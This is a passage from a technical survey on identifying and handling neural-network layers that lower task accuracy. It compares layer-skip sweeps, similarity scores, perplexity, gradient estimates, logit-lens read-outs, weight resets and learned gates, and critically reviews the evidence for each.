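Format doesn't explain all the gains in the table, because two of them, on BIG-Bench and CommonsenseQA, are as large with examples as without. The BIG-Bench task is to classify a logical expression as true or false. If the full model answers "True" too often, the removal could raise accuracy by reducing that bias. Counting how often each model gives each answer would show whether this happened.

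The standard evaluation program also scores several benchmarks by comparing the probabilities of the given options, which avoids parsing. Scored this way, Llama 3.1 8B still gained 3.0 points on Winogrande, 4.4 on CommonsenseQA and 5.2 on BoolQ when a layer was skipped. The full model scored 75.9% on Winogrande, compared with 53.8% when it had to write the answer, so most of its ability had not shown up in the written test. Most of these scores are consistent with tests of 299 questions. On a test of that size, even if no layer hurt accuracy, the best of 32 skips would show a gain of about 3.8 points by chance. If the search used the same questions, the Winogrande gain could be entirely luck.

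Layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B very probably meets the definition of a harmful block on GSM8K-Hard with that prompt, token limit and parser, but this doesn't show that the layer makes the model worse at mathematics. To find out, one could raise the token limit, record how each answer ends, and measure the probability the model assigns to the correct final answer after a fixed solution.

### Explanations for the harm

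Liu and colleagues conjecture that because pretraining covers many tasks, each layer learns features that help on average but may add noise on a particular task. This is plausible, and it implies that different tasks should have different harmful layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing layer 3 helps on GSM8K-Hard and hurts on MATH500, while removing layer 11 does the opposite. But such differences can also come from noisy layer choices or different answer formats, and the conjecture hasn't been tested directly.

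Naim and colleagues argue that competition between tasks does not fully explain redundant layers. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a single task, predicting the values of linear functions from examples in the prompt, and concluded that redundant layers still appear.

In a follow-up paper, *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network, a 12-layer transformer, on functions $f(x) = ax + b$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn between −1 and 1. TALE found no layer worth removing when the test functions came from the same range. When $a$ and $b$ ranged from −2 to 2, removing one layer lowered the mean squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344. Removing the same layer raised the error on the original range from 0.000008 to 0.0118, a factor of about 1,500. Even in a network that learned only one task, a layer that is slightly harmful on unfamiliar inputs can therefore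 be essential on familiar ones.

They report the same pattern in language models, but the evidence is weaker. After fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, they found that no removal improved its 87.5% accuracy on MATH500, but some raised its accuracy on mathematics questions from MMLU from 36.7% to 44.1%. However, the fine-tuning data included all 500 MATH500 problems, each repeated ten times, so the model had probably memorized many of the answers, which almost any change to a network can damage. For a second model, with 120 billion parameters, they call MMLU mathematics the familiar test in the text but list it as unfamiliar in the results table.

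Sharma and colleagues propose that, on unfamiliar inputs, certain layers shift the distances between token vectors away from those the later layers are suited to, and that removing those layers restores the distances. Their main example is layer 3 of the fine-tuned model, which multiplied the length of a typical vector by 8.49 on questions about religion and by only 1.22 on mathematics. But TALE didn't remove layer 3. It did remove layer 25, which multiplied the length by only 1.09 on the religion questions.

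On the 270 high-school mathematics questions in MMLU, accuracy was 36.0% for the full model, 37.8% without layer 23, and 37.5% with layer 23 followed by a matrix that approximately undoes it. Undoing a layer is nearly the same as skipping it, so the similar scores don't show why skipping helps. The gain from skipping the layer is about five questions.

Naim and colleagues first suggested that the harmful layers lose information. They trained a classifier on the residual stream at each depth to estimate how much information the stream held about the right answer. Some layers lowered this estimate, and removing the first layer that TALE picked raised it at the next layer. The follow-up abandons this explanation because TALE also removed layers that raised the estimate. A classifier detects only information in a form it can use, so a drop in the estimate may mean that a layer re-encoded the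 information rather than destroyed it.

The fine-tuning results help to weigh these explanations. This table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B in percent:

| Task | Full model | Pruned | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then pruned | Pruned, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 53.8 | 56.7 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| MMLU | 54.9 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 75.3 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 81.8 |
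| GSM8K-Hard | 15.1 | 37.1 | 42.7 | 50.9 | 54.0 |

On every task, pruning raises accuracy less after fine-tuning than before it. The gain falls from 5.0 points to 0.6 on MMLU and from 22.0 to 8.2 on GSM8K-Hard. The removed layers may have been poorly suited to an unfamiliar task until training adapted them, but the results fit equally well if pruning mostly repaired the answer format, which fine-tuning also teaches.

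On current evidence, format and answer habits are the most likely cause of the very large gains. Poor fit to unfamiliar inputs is the best-supported explanation for the small real gains, mainly because of the experiment with linear functions. The compromise conjecture may be a special case of poor fit, since a narrow task is often unlike most of the training data.

### What to do with a confirmed harmful block

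A better prompt is the first thing to try. If worked examples, a longer token limit or a more lenient parser removes the gain from skipping a block, the block can stay. On GSM8K-Hard, putting eight examples in the prompt raised Llama's accuracy as much as removing a layer did, without changing the network.

If the gain persists, the simplest fix is to set the block's gate to 0 for that task and leave it at 1 for everything else. This is easy to reverse, but the program has to identify which task it is handling. Removing the block permanently is riskier, because layers that look removable on most tasks can still lower accuracy on the same tasks when removed together. Naim and colleagues removed all the layers that their search had found removable on at least 75% of the tasks in a group, then retested Llama 3.1 8B. In the common-sense group, accuracy rose by 0.8 points on ARC-Easy (a set of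 school science questions) but fell by 7.5 on CommonsenseQA and 3.6 on Winogrande. In the reading group, it rose by 0.5 on BoolQ and fell by 8.0 on BIG-Bench.

A partial gate may keep some of the block's benefit. Sharma and colleagues lowered the gate on one layer of their fine-tuned model in steps of 0.2 and measured accuracy on MMLU:

| Gate | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
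| Accuracy | 36.7% | 37.4% | 37.0% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 38.9% |

The paper describes the rise as having no reversals, although accuracy dips between gate values of 0.8 and 0.6. The overall trend suggests the layer hurts accuracy on this task at any strength, so a partial gate has no advantage over a skip here. The layer was chosen because TALE had already selected it for MMLU, so the gain may be inflated.

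With enough labelled data, fine-tuning usually works better than removing layers. On Winogrande, removing layers gained 2.8 points and fine-tuning gained 31.2. Pruning four layers before fine-tuning cut the fine-tuning time by 18.5% and gave a slightly higher final score. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a block that was harmful before may be useful afterwards, and the experimenter needs to repeat the test before keeping the skip.

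Whichever remedy is used, the modified model needs tests beyond the task that motivated it:

- **Other tasks:** Any task that the same model will handle with the block skipped needs its own comparison. Perplexity on general text isn't sensitive enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing about 10% of the layers raised it only from 24.6 to 24.9 on one collection.
- **Long reasoning:** *TELL-TALE*'s multiple-choice tests required a single token. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) removed one layer at a time from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model, and tested whether longer reasoning still improved its answers on the 2024 AIME. Removing even one layer often reduced performance substantially.
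- **Running time:** Skipping a layer saves about 3% of the computation per token in the models that Naim and colleagues tested. But Kang and colleagues found that total running time can increase while accuracy stays about the same, because the model writes longer answers.
- **Confidence:** If another program uses the model's probabilities, for instance to decide when to ask a person, the experimenter should recheck calibration and reset any thresholds.

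## How the sweep compares with other ways of scoring layers

A sweep needs labelled examples and a separate run for every block. Other methods can score layers with less work, but most of them measure the size of a layer's effect without its direction. A harmful block can have as large an effect as a useful one, so low scores from these methods don't reliably identify the layers that hurt accuracy.

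### How far a layer turns the stream

Depth pruning needs a quick way to rank layers. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, proposed block influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between the stream before and after layer $i$:

$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_{i-1}\cdot h_i}{\|h_{i-1}\|\,\|h_i\|}\right]$$

ShortGPT averages each layer's score over the tokens of ordinary text, so it needs no labels. Each pass scores every layer, so $N$ examples take $N$ passes instead of the sweep's $LN$. ShortGPT then removes the layers with the lowest scores.

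Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used a similar measure for a run of $n$ consecutive layers, taken at the last token of each text:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_{i-1}\cdot h_{i+n-1}}{\|h_{i-1}\|\,\|h_{i+n-1}\|}\right)$$

They remove the run with the smallest angular distance $d$, and can then repair some of the damage with a little fine-tuning, which they call healing. Measuring a whole run helps when neighboring layers cancel each other out. If one layer adds a vector and the next subtracts it, each may have a high block influence, but the distance across both is zero. Patrawala and colleagues found partial cancellation in most of the model families they studied.

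Both scores assume that if a layer barely changes the stream, the later layers will do nearly the same thing without it. That can fail in both directions. Suppose the stream has three numbers, and the network answers "positive" if the second one is above zero:

| Stream before | Block adds | Block influence | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −0.1, 0) | (0, 0.2, 0) | 0.0002 | Changes it to "positive" |
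| (10, 0.1, 0) | (0, −0.2, 0) | 0.0002 | Changes it to "not positive" |
| (10, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, 10) | 0.29 | None |

If the right answer is "positive", the first block is essential and the second is harmful, but they have the same score. The third block contributes nothing, but its score is more than a thousand times higher. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so block 1 in the three-block example, which triples the stream, has a block influence of zero.

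In real models, too, low block influence does not predict how removing layers will affect a particular task. Men and colleagues removed the layers with the lowest block influence from Llama 2 7B, which cut 27% of the model. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%, but the score on XSum, a summarization task, fell from 19.4 to 0.67. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.7%. Removing about a quarter of Llama 2 13B by the same rule lowered BoolQ accuracy from 82.4% to 62.5%.

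Gromov and colleagues saw a similar split between tasks. Llama 2 70B kept most of its MMLU accuracy until they had removed between 40% and 50% of its layers, but its accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible endings) fell with any amount of pruning. They also tried removing the deepest layers except the last, without measuring similarity. After healing, this did nearly as well as choosing layers by similarity. Much of the benefit of a similarity score in depth pruning may therefore come from picking late layers, which are safer to remove than early ones.

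Block influence is still a reasonable pruning rule. In Men and colleagues' comparison, it did better than ranking layers by position or by the relative size of their output. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared it with a score based on how much removing each layer changes a global measure of the stream. Removing layers in order of block influence raised perplexity less.

### Perplexity, and what happened when similarity guided TALE

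A perplexity score comes from skipping a layer and measuring how well the model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Scoring layers by perplexity needs no labels, because the text itself contains the right answers. Scoring every layer takes $LN$ passes, the same number as a sweep on one-token answers. Perplexity can also show that a layer is harmful, since it falls if the model predicts text better without that layer. Naim and colleagues report that after TALE removed about 10% of Lucie 7B, the model's perplexity fell from 46.1 to 36.4 on one collection of text and from 52.5 to 43.8 on another.

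A score based on perplexity or loss measures harm to text prediction, which can be a poor guide to performance on a particular task. When Men and colleagues removed five of the 32 layers from a compressed Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42 but MMLU accuracy stayed at 43.17%. When Gromov and colleagues removed increasing numbers of layers and then healed the model, loss on ordinary text rose slowly and smoothly, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed to chance.

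SLEB, a pruning method from 2024, combines the two kinds of score. According to Naim and colleagues, it selects layers by cosine similarity and checks the removals with perplexity. To test whether the scoring rule matters, they replaced task accuracy with cosine similarity as the rule for choosing layers in TALE's greedy search. The search removed two layers from Llama, and ARC-Easy accuracy fell from 79.5% to 58.5%, whereas removals chosen by accuracy had raised it.

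This is the most direct comparison available, but its details are not fully consistent. The paper reports that the pruned model ran 1.32 times as fast, but in its timing results that speedup requires removing about eight layers, not two. In other tables, the full Llama 3.1 8B model scores 87% to 89% on ARC-Easy. The paper also says that guiding TALE by perplexity causes similar losses, but the table it cites for this contains perplexities and no accuracies.

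The scoring rule may not explain the whole gap, either. Naim and colleagues gave SLEB and another method, BlockPruner, the same validation data and accuracy metric as TALE. On ARC-Easy they reached 61.0% and 64.6%, compared with TALE's 76.7%. If all three methods were really using the same metric, the remaining difference must come from how they search. (In a separate comparison on Llama 2 13B, the results for SLEB and BlockPruner are identical to the decimal on all three tasks, which looks like a copying error.)

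Even so, a loss of 21 points is far too large to be due to chance on a test of ordinary size. We would also expect it from the small example above, since a layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream can still be necessary for the task.

### The slope of the loss at the gate

Gradients offer a cheaper estimate that keeps the direction of the effect. Let $\mathcal{L}(g)$ be the average loss on labelled examples when one block's gate is $g$ and all the others are 1. A first-order Taylor expansion around the trained network gives

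$$\mathcal{L}(0)-\mathcal{L}(1)\approx-\mathcal{L}'(1)$$

If the slope $\mathcal{L}'(1)$ is positive, turning the block up raises the loss, so skipping it should lower the loss. Since $h_i = h_{i-1} + g f_i(h_{i-1})$, the chain rule gives the slope as

$$\mathcal{L}'(1)=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{h_i}\mathcal{L}\cdot f_i(h_{i-1})\right]$$

The estimate is the dot product of the block's output with the gradient where that output enters the residual stream. The gradient passes back through all the later blocks, so the estimate includes their response to a small change in the gate.

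One forward and one backward pass give the slope for every block. A backward pass takes roughly twice the compute of a forward pass, so 1,000 examples take about as much compute as 3,000 forward passes, compared with 32,000 for the skips in a 32-layer sweep. As with partial gates, the method needs the true labels. It estimates changes in loss rather than accuracy, because accuracy changes in jumps and so has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

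The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same from $g=1$ to $g=0$. It doesn't in the partial-gate example, where the scores of the two examples were $1.6-2g$, which should be positive, and $0.3-g$, which should be negative. With the usual logistic loss, the slope at $g=1$ gives an estimated reduction of 0.43 in average loss from skipping the block, but the actual reduction is 0.14.

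Adding the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}''(1)$, makes the predicted reduction almost exact, at 0.137. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (2017) uses second derivatives to choose which individual weights to prune. For a gate, though, the second-order term helps only if the loss curves gently.

Estimates based on the loss's derivatives can be far too low when the network is very confident. Suppose $g$ scales the block's output, and the right class leads by $8g-2$. The lead is 6 in the full network ($g=1$) and −2 with the block skipped ($g=0$), so skipping the block makes the answer wrong. But at $g=1$ the loss is already so close to zero that its slope is tiny. The first-order estimate of the rise in loss is 0.02 and the second-order estimate is 0.10, while the actual rise is 2.12.

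The step is also likely to be too large when the block's output is large compared with the residual stream, because the later normalizations then respond strongly non-linearly. The slope is therefore least reliable for the blocks that matter most, such as the first block of a transformer.

The slope can be made exact by averaging it over all the gate values on the way, since

$$\mathcal{L}(0)-\mathcal{L}(1)=-\int_0^1\mathcal{L}'(g)\,dg$$

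But only one gate can move at a time, so this takes several forward and backward passes per block, while actually skipping the block takes one forward pass. The slope is more useful as a screen. The experimenter computes it for every block, skips the blocks that look harmful and a few chosen at random, and compares the estimates with the measured changes in loss. If the estimates and measurements disagree badly, the full sweep is worth running.

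### Layers that merge examples from different classes

Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021), in *Auto-tuning of Deep Neural Networks by Conflicting Layer Removal*, wanted to find layers that lower test accuracy without having to skip them. They looked for layers that produce the same output for examples with different labels. Two examples $i$ and $j$ are "bundled" at a layer if their outputs $a_i$ and $a_j$ satisfy

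$$\frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{B}|}\,\|a_i-a_j\|_\infty\le \mathrm{res}(W)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the batch size and $\mathrm{res}(W)$ is the smallest difference that the number format can represent for the layer's weights. The learning rate and batch size appear because the test asks whether the difference is large enough to affect a weight update during training.

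A bundle is conflicting if it contains more than one class. The bundle entropy averages the mixture of classes over all bundles $D$:

$$H=-\sum_D\frac{|D|}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_c p_D(c)\ln p_D(c)$$

Here $p_D(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in bundle $D$. In a set of two cats and two dogs, if one cat and one dog share an output and the other two animals each have a unique output, the entropy is $\tfrac{2}{4}\ln 2$, or about 0.35. If all four share an output, it is about 0.69. It is zero when no bundle mixes classes. The calculation needs labels, but one pass over about 2,000 training examples is enough for all the layers.

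In networks without shortcuts, high entropy accompanied low accuracy. On CIFAR, Peer and colleagues found zero entropy in networks of 10 to 40 layers. In deeper networks, entropy rose as accuracy fell. At 120 layers, entropy was close to its maximum for ten classes and accuracy was no better than chance.

In residual networks the entropy was zero at every depth, because the shortcut carries the differences between examples past the block. Peer and colleagues therefore measured each block's output before the shortcut was added. In a 120-layer residual network trained on CIFAR, about 60% of the blocks had conflicts in that output.

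They then deleted blocks from the trained network, as Veit and colleagues had done, but compared deleting conflicting blocks, non-conflicting blocks and random ones. Deleting conflicting blocks had little effect on test error until more than 60% of the layers were gone, or more than 50% on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Deleting non-conflicting blocks raised the error abruptly. Deleting random blocks gave errors in between, which varied much more over the 15 repetitions.

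This is good evidence that the entropy can identify removable blocks. It doesn't show that those blocks lowered accuracy, although the paper's abstract describes the method as finding layers that do. Evidence of harm would be a drop in error when the blocks were deleted, but Peer and colleagues report only that deleting them had a minor effect. Their algorithm for choosing a network's depth doesn't show harm either. It produced networks of 17 to 24 layers without shortcuts, which scored 0.1 to 0.9 points below the best residual network on all four data sets.

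Peer and colleagues' explanation of why conflicting blocks can be removed is also incomplete. They argue that such a block adds the same vector to the examples it bundles, so the network doesn't need it. But later blocks can depend on a constant vector, which is why zero and mean replacement can give such different results. A block whose outputs are all tiny would also bundle nearly everything, so the entropy may partly measure output size. Deleting the same number of blocks with the smallest outputs would test this.

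### Right answers that later layers overturn

A more direct way to look for harm is to read out an answer partway through the network and check whether later layers make it worse. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached six small classifiers to each of four image networks, at depths between 15% and 90% of the total computation. In one version they trained only the added classifiers, leaving the network unchanged. They used the term "overthinking" for cases where an internal classifier was already right, and called the effect destructive if the final answer was then wrong.

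VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the test images in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. For 16% of the test images, the network's final answer was wrong but at least one internal classifier had given the right one. Across all the networks, such cases made up as much as half of the errors.

These figures make the later layers look worse than they are, because each image gets seven chances to be classified correctly. If six internal classifiers each had an independent 5% chance of being right on an image that the network gets wrong, at least one would be right 26% of the time. In practice, nobody knows which classifier to trust. When Kaya and colleagues stopped at the first answer that was confident enough, without changing the network's weights, VGG-16 gained 1.8 points on Tiny ImageNet. The largest gain across the 12 combinations of network and data set was 2.7 points.

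In the clearest case of late harm, the researchers trained a VGG-16 with a backdoor that made it classify any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final classifier 12%. A sweep couldn't have been run on this network, because VGG has no shortcuts.

Language models don't need extra classifiers. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own final normalization and output matrix $W_U$ to the stream at any depth:

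$$p^{(i)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)\big)$$

Reading out an answer at each layer takes one pass per example, plus an output-layer calculation at each depth. It needs labels only to judge whether the answers are right. Naim and colleagues used a similar read-out before they developed TALE, and were surprised that intermediate layers often gave more accurate answers than the last one.

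*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to find where a model suppresses the right answer when counting the characters in a word. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites a study in which false examples in the prompt could override a correct internal answer at a critical layer.

A falling probability can also be the correct response to a prompt. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a 28-layer model received prompts that prohibited a certain word. When the model complied, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. When the model used the word anyway, the probability kept rising. In that task, the model complied because its late layers overturned the leading answer.

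A read-out also tests a different change from a skip. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out that the logit lens in effect assumes that all the remaining layers add nothing. Reading out after block 10 of 32 is like skipping the last 22 blocks together, whereas a sweep skips one block at a time and still runs the later blocks on the changed input.

The two methods can therefore identify different blocks as harmful. Suppose the right answer is "positive", the stream starts at 1, and blocks A and B each subtract 2. The read-outs are 1, −1 and −3, so the answer first becomes wrong after A. But skipping either block still leaves the stream at −1, so a sweep would find no harmful block. In the over-correction example, where A added 2 and B subtracted 3, the read-outs were 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The read-out correctly identifies B, but the sweep can't distinguish the two blocks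 because skipping either one fixes the answer. A read-out is therefore a useful second step after a sweep.

On its own, the logit lens provides weaker evidence than the sweep. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the logit lens depends on the stream already being in the format that the output layer uses. A wrong answer at an early layer may only mean that the information is there in another form. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that a read-out shows what information is present, not what the model uses.

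*MicroLens* (2026) gives an example of the second problem, from a small Gemma model answering two-step questions. At the word "Dallas", a version of the lens could read "Texas" from layer 7, and swapping it for another state at that point redirected the answer 92–98% of the time. "Texas" was just as readable at the last token of the prompt, but swapping it there after the handoff layer almost never changed the answer.

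### Resetting a block's weights

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset a layer's weights instead of skipping the layer. They either restored the weights to their initial random values or drew new random ones. They then measured test error without retraining, and called the layer "ambient" if the reset barely changed the error and "critical" otherwise.

In a small conventional network trained on MNIST, replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. Restoring a layer's original random weights seriously reduced accuracy only for the first layer. The later layers apparently relied on their particular starting weights but had needed little further training. Many residual blocks tolerated both kinds of reset, perhaps because the shortcut carries most of the signal.

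Resetting a typical block did less damage in deeper networks. On ImageNet, resetting one block raised the error of a 50-layer residual network from 34.7% to 38.5% on average, and that of a 152-layer network from 31.7% to 32.4%. These averages leave out the first block of each stage. As with skips, the damage from resetting several layers together wasn't the sum of the damage from resetting each one alone. A 152-layer network performed poorly when all its ambient layers were reset together, but much better when a different selection of about half the layers was reset.

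Resetting each block to its starting weights takes $LN$ passes, like a sweep, and requires labels if the measure is accuracy. It also requires a copy of the starting weights, which published models rarely include. In principle it can identify a harmful block, since accuracy would rise if the block's training had made the network worse. But a reset block still adds something to the residual stream, so the result depends on what the random weights compute.

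A block can be ambient and still contribute something that a skip would remove, because even random weights can be useful. Zhang and colleagues trained new 152-layer networks on ImageNet in which most of the blocks kept their random starting weights throughout. These networks had an error of 35.8%, compared with 41.5% when they removed the same blocks before training. With 50 layers, keeping the random blocks gave a higher error (44.4%) than removing them (41.5%).

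In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) reset single convolutions, rather than whole blocks, in 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same ImageNet images with different methods. Their score, criticality, is the cosine distance between a network's output probabilities before and after the reset. It needs no labels, but it therefore can't show whether a reset corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one, so it can't be used on its own to find layers that hurt accuracy.

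No layer was dispensable under every training method. One convolution in the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but 95% in a network trained with PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures. Training on adversarial images made early layers more critical, while several modern training recipes made deeper layers less important. This is another reason to treat a block's sweep score as specific to one trained checkpoint.

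### Gates that the network learns

An experimenter can also train a network to select which blocks to skip. BlockDrop and SkipNet, two 2018 methods for image classifiers, make this selection separately for each image. BlockDrop has a second network that takes the image as input and lists all the blocks to run, while SkipNet puts a small gate in front of each block to determine whether it runs. Both use reinforcement learning with a reward for saving computation.

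*ResNet Sparsifier* (Yu, Yu and Ramalingam, 2018) sets a block's output to zero during training whenever every number in it is smaller than a fixed threshold. A block that stays below the threshold gets no signal from the classification loss, so the usual penalty on large weights shrinks its weights to zero. On CIFAR-100, this cut a 752-layer network to less than a third of its depth, and error fell from 24.8% to 23.8%. But the two networks were trained differently, so the result doesn't show that skipping the same blocks in the ordinary network would have reduced its error.

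A current method for language models is GateSkip, which Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. It puts a gate after each attention and MLP half:

$$h_i=h_{i-1}+f_i(h_{i-1})\odot\sigma(W_g h_{i-1}+b)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element, so every token has its own gate for every channel. The bias $b$ starts at 5, so the gates start at about 0.993 and leave the model almost unchanged. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large gates. When the model runs, each layer skips the tokens with the lowest average gates.

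A low gate is not evidence of harm, because the penalty pushes useful blocks down too. Suppose a single gate adds $c(1-g)^2$ to the loss, so that its best value is exactly 1, and the penalty adds $\lambda g$. The total is lowest at

$$g=1-\frac{\lambda}{2c}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ and $c=0.1$, the learned gate is 0.5, although the block works best at full strength.

GateSkip also trains all the model's weights along with the gates, so the gates reflect the retrained model rather than the original. This training changed accuracy even with nothing skipped. On two tasks that require written answers, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 36.5% to 49.0%. On multiple-choice tests scored by probability, where the model was trained on general web text, accuracy fell from 46.3% to 36.7%.

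Laitenberger and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model, froze it and then trained only the gates. Accuracy on the written tasks was 14.9%, compared with 26.8% when they trained the model and gates together. They conclude that the model has to adapt so that its residual stream carries the information the gates need. Adapting the model is sensible when the goal is to make it faster, but it rules out using the gates to diagnose the original model.

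On a written version of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the 1-billion-parameter model with gates scored 14.3% with nothing skipped and 29.8% with a quarter of the computation skipped. This gain may not mean that the skipped computation was hurting accuracy, because both scores are far below the 50% that guessing would give on PIQA's two-option questions. Many answers were probably in a form that the evaluation couldn't accept, as in the cases where removing a layer from a language model seemed to improve it.

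Learned gates could test for harm if the experimenter froze the model, dropped the penalty, learned one number per block on labelled task examples and measured accuracy on separate ones. This would automatically search for the best partial gates. But because training adjusts all the gates together, a low value for one block would still not show what happens when only that block is skipped.

### Choosing a method

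To show that one block lowers accuracy in a trained network, the experimenter has to skip that block and score labelled examples. If $LN$ passes take too much compute, the slope at the gate can suggest which blocks to skip first. Once a test on fresh data has confirmed that a block is harmful, read-outs can help show where the right answer gets lost. If the aim is only a smaller model, the experimenter can start with block influence, which takes little compute, as long as the pruned model is then tested on the tasks it will perform. Shapley values suit the separate problem of dividing credit among blocks that work together.

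| Method | Compute for $L$ blocks and $N$ examples | Labels | Can it register harm? | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | $LN$ forward passes | Yes | Yes, for the chosen task and metric | Does the network do better without this block? |
| Block influence, angular distance | $N$ forward passes | No | No | Which layers should depth pruning try first? |
| Perplexity after a skip | $LN$ forward passes | No, the text supplies the answers | Only harm to text prediction | Does the model still predict ordinary text well? |
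| Slope at the gate | $N$ forward and backward passes, or about $3N$ forward passes | Yes | Yes, in the loss and for small changes | Which blocks are worth skipping if a full sweep costs too much? |
| Bundle entropy | One pass over about 2,000 training examples | Yes | Not directly in a residual network | Which blocks fail to separate the classes? |
| Intermediate read-out | $N$ forward passes plus an output calculation at each depth, and training for any added classifiers | To judge the answers | It shows where a right answer is lost, but not what a skip would do | At what depth does the answer change? |
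| Weight reset | $LN$ forward passes | For accuracy, but not for criticality | Yes with accuracy, no with criticality | Did training this block matter? |
| Learned gates | Fine-tuning | Text or task labels | Not with a penalty on the gates or with the model's weights also changing | How can a retrained model run faster? |
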